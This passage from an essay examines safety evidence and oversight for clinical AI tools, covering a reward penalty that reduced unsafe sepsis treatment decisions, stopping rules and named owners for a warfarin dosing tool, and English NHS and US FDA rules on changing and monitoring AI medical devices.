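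The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for each unsafe decision in the training records, while keeping the points for survival or death at the end. The team chose 30 points by trial and error, because it was enough to change the system's recommendations.

In the original design, survival scores +100 and death −100, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 2 points to the expected score. If the scale stayed the same, the system would still choose an unsafe action, despite the penalty, when it estimated that the action would raise the chance of survival by more than roughly 15 percentage points.

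| Who decides | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained system made about 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to correct untreated low blood pressure.

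This is a modest improvement. The retrained system would still have made nearly 19,000 decisions that its developers had labelled unsafe. A fixed rule could block all of them, but it would also block some good decisions, since doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain injury. A penalty allows such exceptions, which is easier to accept while a doctor reviews the advice. If the system gave the drugs by itself, the argument for a fixed rule would be much stronger.

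The penalties cover only four hazards. Festor and colleagues name others that a finished system would have to avoid, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

### What past records can't show

Some of the decisions labelled unsafe may have been correct. Scenario A accounts for roughly 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, and clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. Some end-of-life patients will also have remained in the data, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. Both problems would make the clinicians look more dangerous than they were.

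The study also didn't test whether patients did worse after an unsafe decision. The team counted unsafe decisions in the same records it had used to train the system, so the reduction might be smaller in new patients.

When evaluated on past records in the usual way, the retrained system scored 90, the original 99.5 and the clinicians 0. Festor and colleagues point out that a harsher reward necessarily lowers the score, and see little sign of a trade-off between safety and performance. But the scores are hard to believe as forecasts. On a scale where +100 means that everyone survives and −100 that everyone dies, 99.5 would mean one death in 400 patients, and 0 would mean that half the clinicians' patients died. About a fifth of such patients actually die within 90 days.

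Burton and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as how to test a system's advice without following it, when following it might be dangerous. A trial in which doctors follow the advice would give the best evidence, but doctors may refuse when a recommendation seems unwise. Shadow deployment is an intermediate step in which the system runs on live patient data and nobody acts on its output. This can reveal missing data and strange recommendations, but not whether patients would have done better on the recommended dose.

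Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they left field testing for later. They contributed a method that others can repeat. They named the hazards, counted them, changed the system and counted again, which is much more useful to a regulator than a general assurance that the software performs well.

### The cost of keeping a system narrow

A safety case is much easier to write when developers restrict the system, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Burton and colleagues also give the example of self-driving cars, whose makers limit them to certain stretches of road, restrict their use in bad weather or prevent them from overtaking. Engineers then have fewer situations to test, but the car is less useful.

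Suppose a dosing tool prevents one serious bleed for every 100 patients it covers, and a hospital uses it for only 400 of its 1,000 warfarin patients, preventing four bleeds. If the tool worked equally well for the other 600, extending it to them would prevent six more. But those 600 have kidney disease, and the available evidence can't rule out that the tool would cause two extra bleeds per 100 of them, or 12 in all. The hospital needs more evidence before it can sensibly decide whether to extend the tool to these patients.

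Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax such restrictions gradually as they gather evidence. That evidence has to be relevant to the restriction being relaxed. Ten years of good results in the 400 patients would provide little evidence about kidney disease. The hospital could learn more by running the tool in shadow mode for the other 600 and then letting doctors see its advice for some of those patients.

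### What a decision to widen authority would need

If the hospital now wants the warfarin tool to change some doses without a doctor's approval, it should first state exactly when the tool may do so. For example, the tool might adjust doses by up to 10% in adults with stable kidney function and an INR from the past week, and send everyone else to a doctor. A vague permission to handle "routine cases" would let the tool's use expand without anyone deciding that it should.

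The hospital also needs outcome data. It should compare bleeds and strokes in patients whose dose the software chose with those in similar patients whose doctors chose the dose. Agreement between doctors and the software, the main measure in Utah's pilot, wouldn't be enough.

Stopping rules are easier to follow if the hospital writes them before it has a reason to excuse errors. Suppose it will tolerate a serious error in 0.5% of dose changes, and pharmacists check 200 changes a month. They should find about one error a month. If the rule is to stop the tool when they find four, chance alone would trigger it in about 2% of months. If the true error rate rises to 2%, the rule has only a 57% chance of stopping the tool in any one month. Checking 1,000 changes a month and stopping at 11 errors would raise that chance to 99%, with false alarms in about 1% of months. These figures assume that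 the pharmacists recognise every error.

A stopping rule works only if staff can take over from the tool. The hospital needs enough staff who stay in practice at choosing doses, and it should rehearse the handover. The hospital could also withdraw the tool's authority without switching it off, by making it advisory again or limiting it to a smaller group of patients while engineers look for the fault.

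Finding the fault will require a log of every decision that includes the data the tool used, the software version, the dose and any human intervention. One named person at the hospital should be responsible for the decision to widen authority and have the power to reverse it without asking the vendor. Mapping duties beforehand can identify this person. A committee would be a poorer choice because of the bystander effect.

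### England's clinical risk standards

England already requires some of this by law. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, DCB0129 applies to developers of health software and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that adopt it. Both groups must carry out a risk assessment. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* adds that manufacturers must keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists what suppliers going through one NHS assurance process submit to show that they comply: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log with version control or timestamps.

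These rules nearly require a named owner, and they apply to the deployer as well as the developer. A hazard log with dated updates could also become the basis of a dynamic safety case if someone at the hospital keeps looking for new hazards to add.

NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to account for AI and more connected systems, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. HTN reports that it asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices and whether different standards should replace them. Software that changes a patient's dose would normally count as a medical device, so the answers will affect the tools with the most authority.

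### The FDA's rules on planned changes

Under final FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer in the United States can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

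Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the method should cover monitoring in real use, including what triggers action and when to return to an earlier version. This is a stopping rule for the software, but it restores an earlier version rather than handing decisions back to a doctor. A company that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

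Changes made under these plans must stay within the device's intended use, which limits scope creep. A company could plan to retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, or to extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but it couldn't use the plan to add a new kind of prediction or to offer the skin-lesion tool directly to patients. An insulin pump that went from withholding insulin to adding it would probably also need a new submission. The guidance therefore works well for software that improves at the same job, and it requires the regulator to review most increases in scope or authority again.

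### The FDA's 2026 consultation

Generative AI is harder to fit into this scheme because it accepts almost any question and its answers vary. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual testing (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper rates risk on two scales. The first is the severity of the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. The second, as Lenz (2026) summarizes it in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is the system's activity, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The paper therefore accounts for authority more directly than the international risk categories of 2014 do.

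Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. Its authority could then increase within a few minutes, without an update or any decision by the hospital.

The FDA is considering tests of competence before a product goes on sale, modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. Developers would first run the finished product through standard tests, then confirm the results with real patient data, shadow deployment or, in some cases, a clinical study. Once the product is on sale, they might repeat the tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks how companies should detect changes that another firm makes to the underlying model, and whether agents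 need extra oversight.

The most important question may be whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Habli and colleagues' argument supports doing this to some extent, since tests before deployment can't settle everything. But the patients treated in the first months would bear the extra risk. The trade-off makes most sense for a system that starts with little authority, because a doctor can still stop its mistakes while the evidence comes in. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant in practice to make this trade-off for other devices, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

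None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as for discussion only. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper doesn't say how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, and that formal policy could take months or years. Until then, a hospital that wants to give a generative system more authority will have to write most of its own criteria.

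### Objections to more monitoring

The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating devices by independence and consequences, but wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, without sharp lines between categories. If a small difference in the FDA's classification greatly increased the burden on a device's maker, companies might design devices to avoid the stricter category instead of to reduce risk. For instance, a developer could add an approval button that nobody has time to use, so that an autonomous product counts as supervised.

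Device makers had already objected to new monitoring rules when the FDA asked in September 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade group AdvaMed, which wants the agency to use existing quality-system rules rather than build a separate framework for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that its members must already collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. The objection has some force, because duplicate reports would take staff time away from fixing faults.

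However, complaints are a poor way to find the faults that matter most here, because a doctor who doesn't notice a wrong recommendation won't complain about it. The patients and users of a "locked" model can also change even though the model doesn't change by itself, as with the kidney-injury model whose false alarms increased over the years. This is a reason to monitor locked models after sale, although the manufacturers' association suggests that they may not need it (MedTech Dive).

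### Whether hospitals can do the monitoring

Hospitals see the need for monitoring but mostly want manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that bias, invented output and declining performance make checks after deployment necessary, but that some hospitals, particularly small rural ones, may lack the staff or resources for them. The American College of Surgeons likewise wants vendors to be responsible. In the 2026 consultation, provider groups argued that the makers of generative tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

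The association represents hospitals and has an interest in passing the monitoring work to others. Its comments are good reason to believe that some hospitals can't monitor their tools, but they don't show how many hospitals do monitor them, or how well. This uncertainty matters because developers may not know how the tools perform in clinics either. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA has noted that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will perform in a clinic.

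Manufacturers also can't do all the monitoring alone. The maker of the warfarin tool can see what the tool recommends, but learns that a patient bled only if the hospital reports it. The hospital association has asked the FDA to add AI-specific details to its injury reports, which now classify events only as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. Even with those details, the reports would omit some effects on patients. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group, told the agency that patients experience a misfiring device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed.

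A regulator could limit a system to giving advice at any hospital that can't supply outcome data. That would protect patients from software acting unmonitored, but hospitals with too few staff to monitor software may also have too few doctors, and so gain the most from software that acts by itself. The FDA is considering whether qualified outside organisations could run some of the tests before approval. A similar body could monitor results for a group of small hospitals, as long as each hospital could still stop the system and had someone on duty who could take over.
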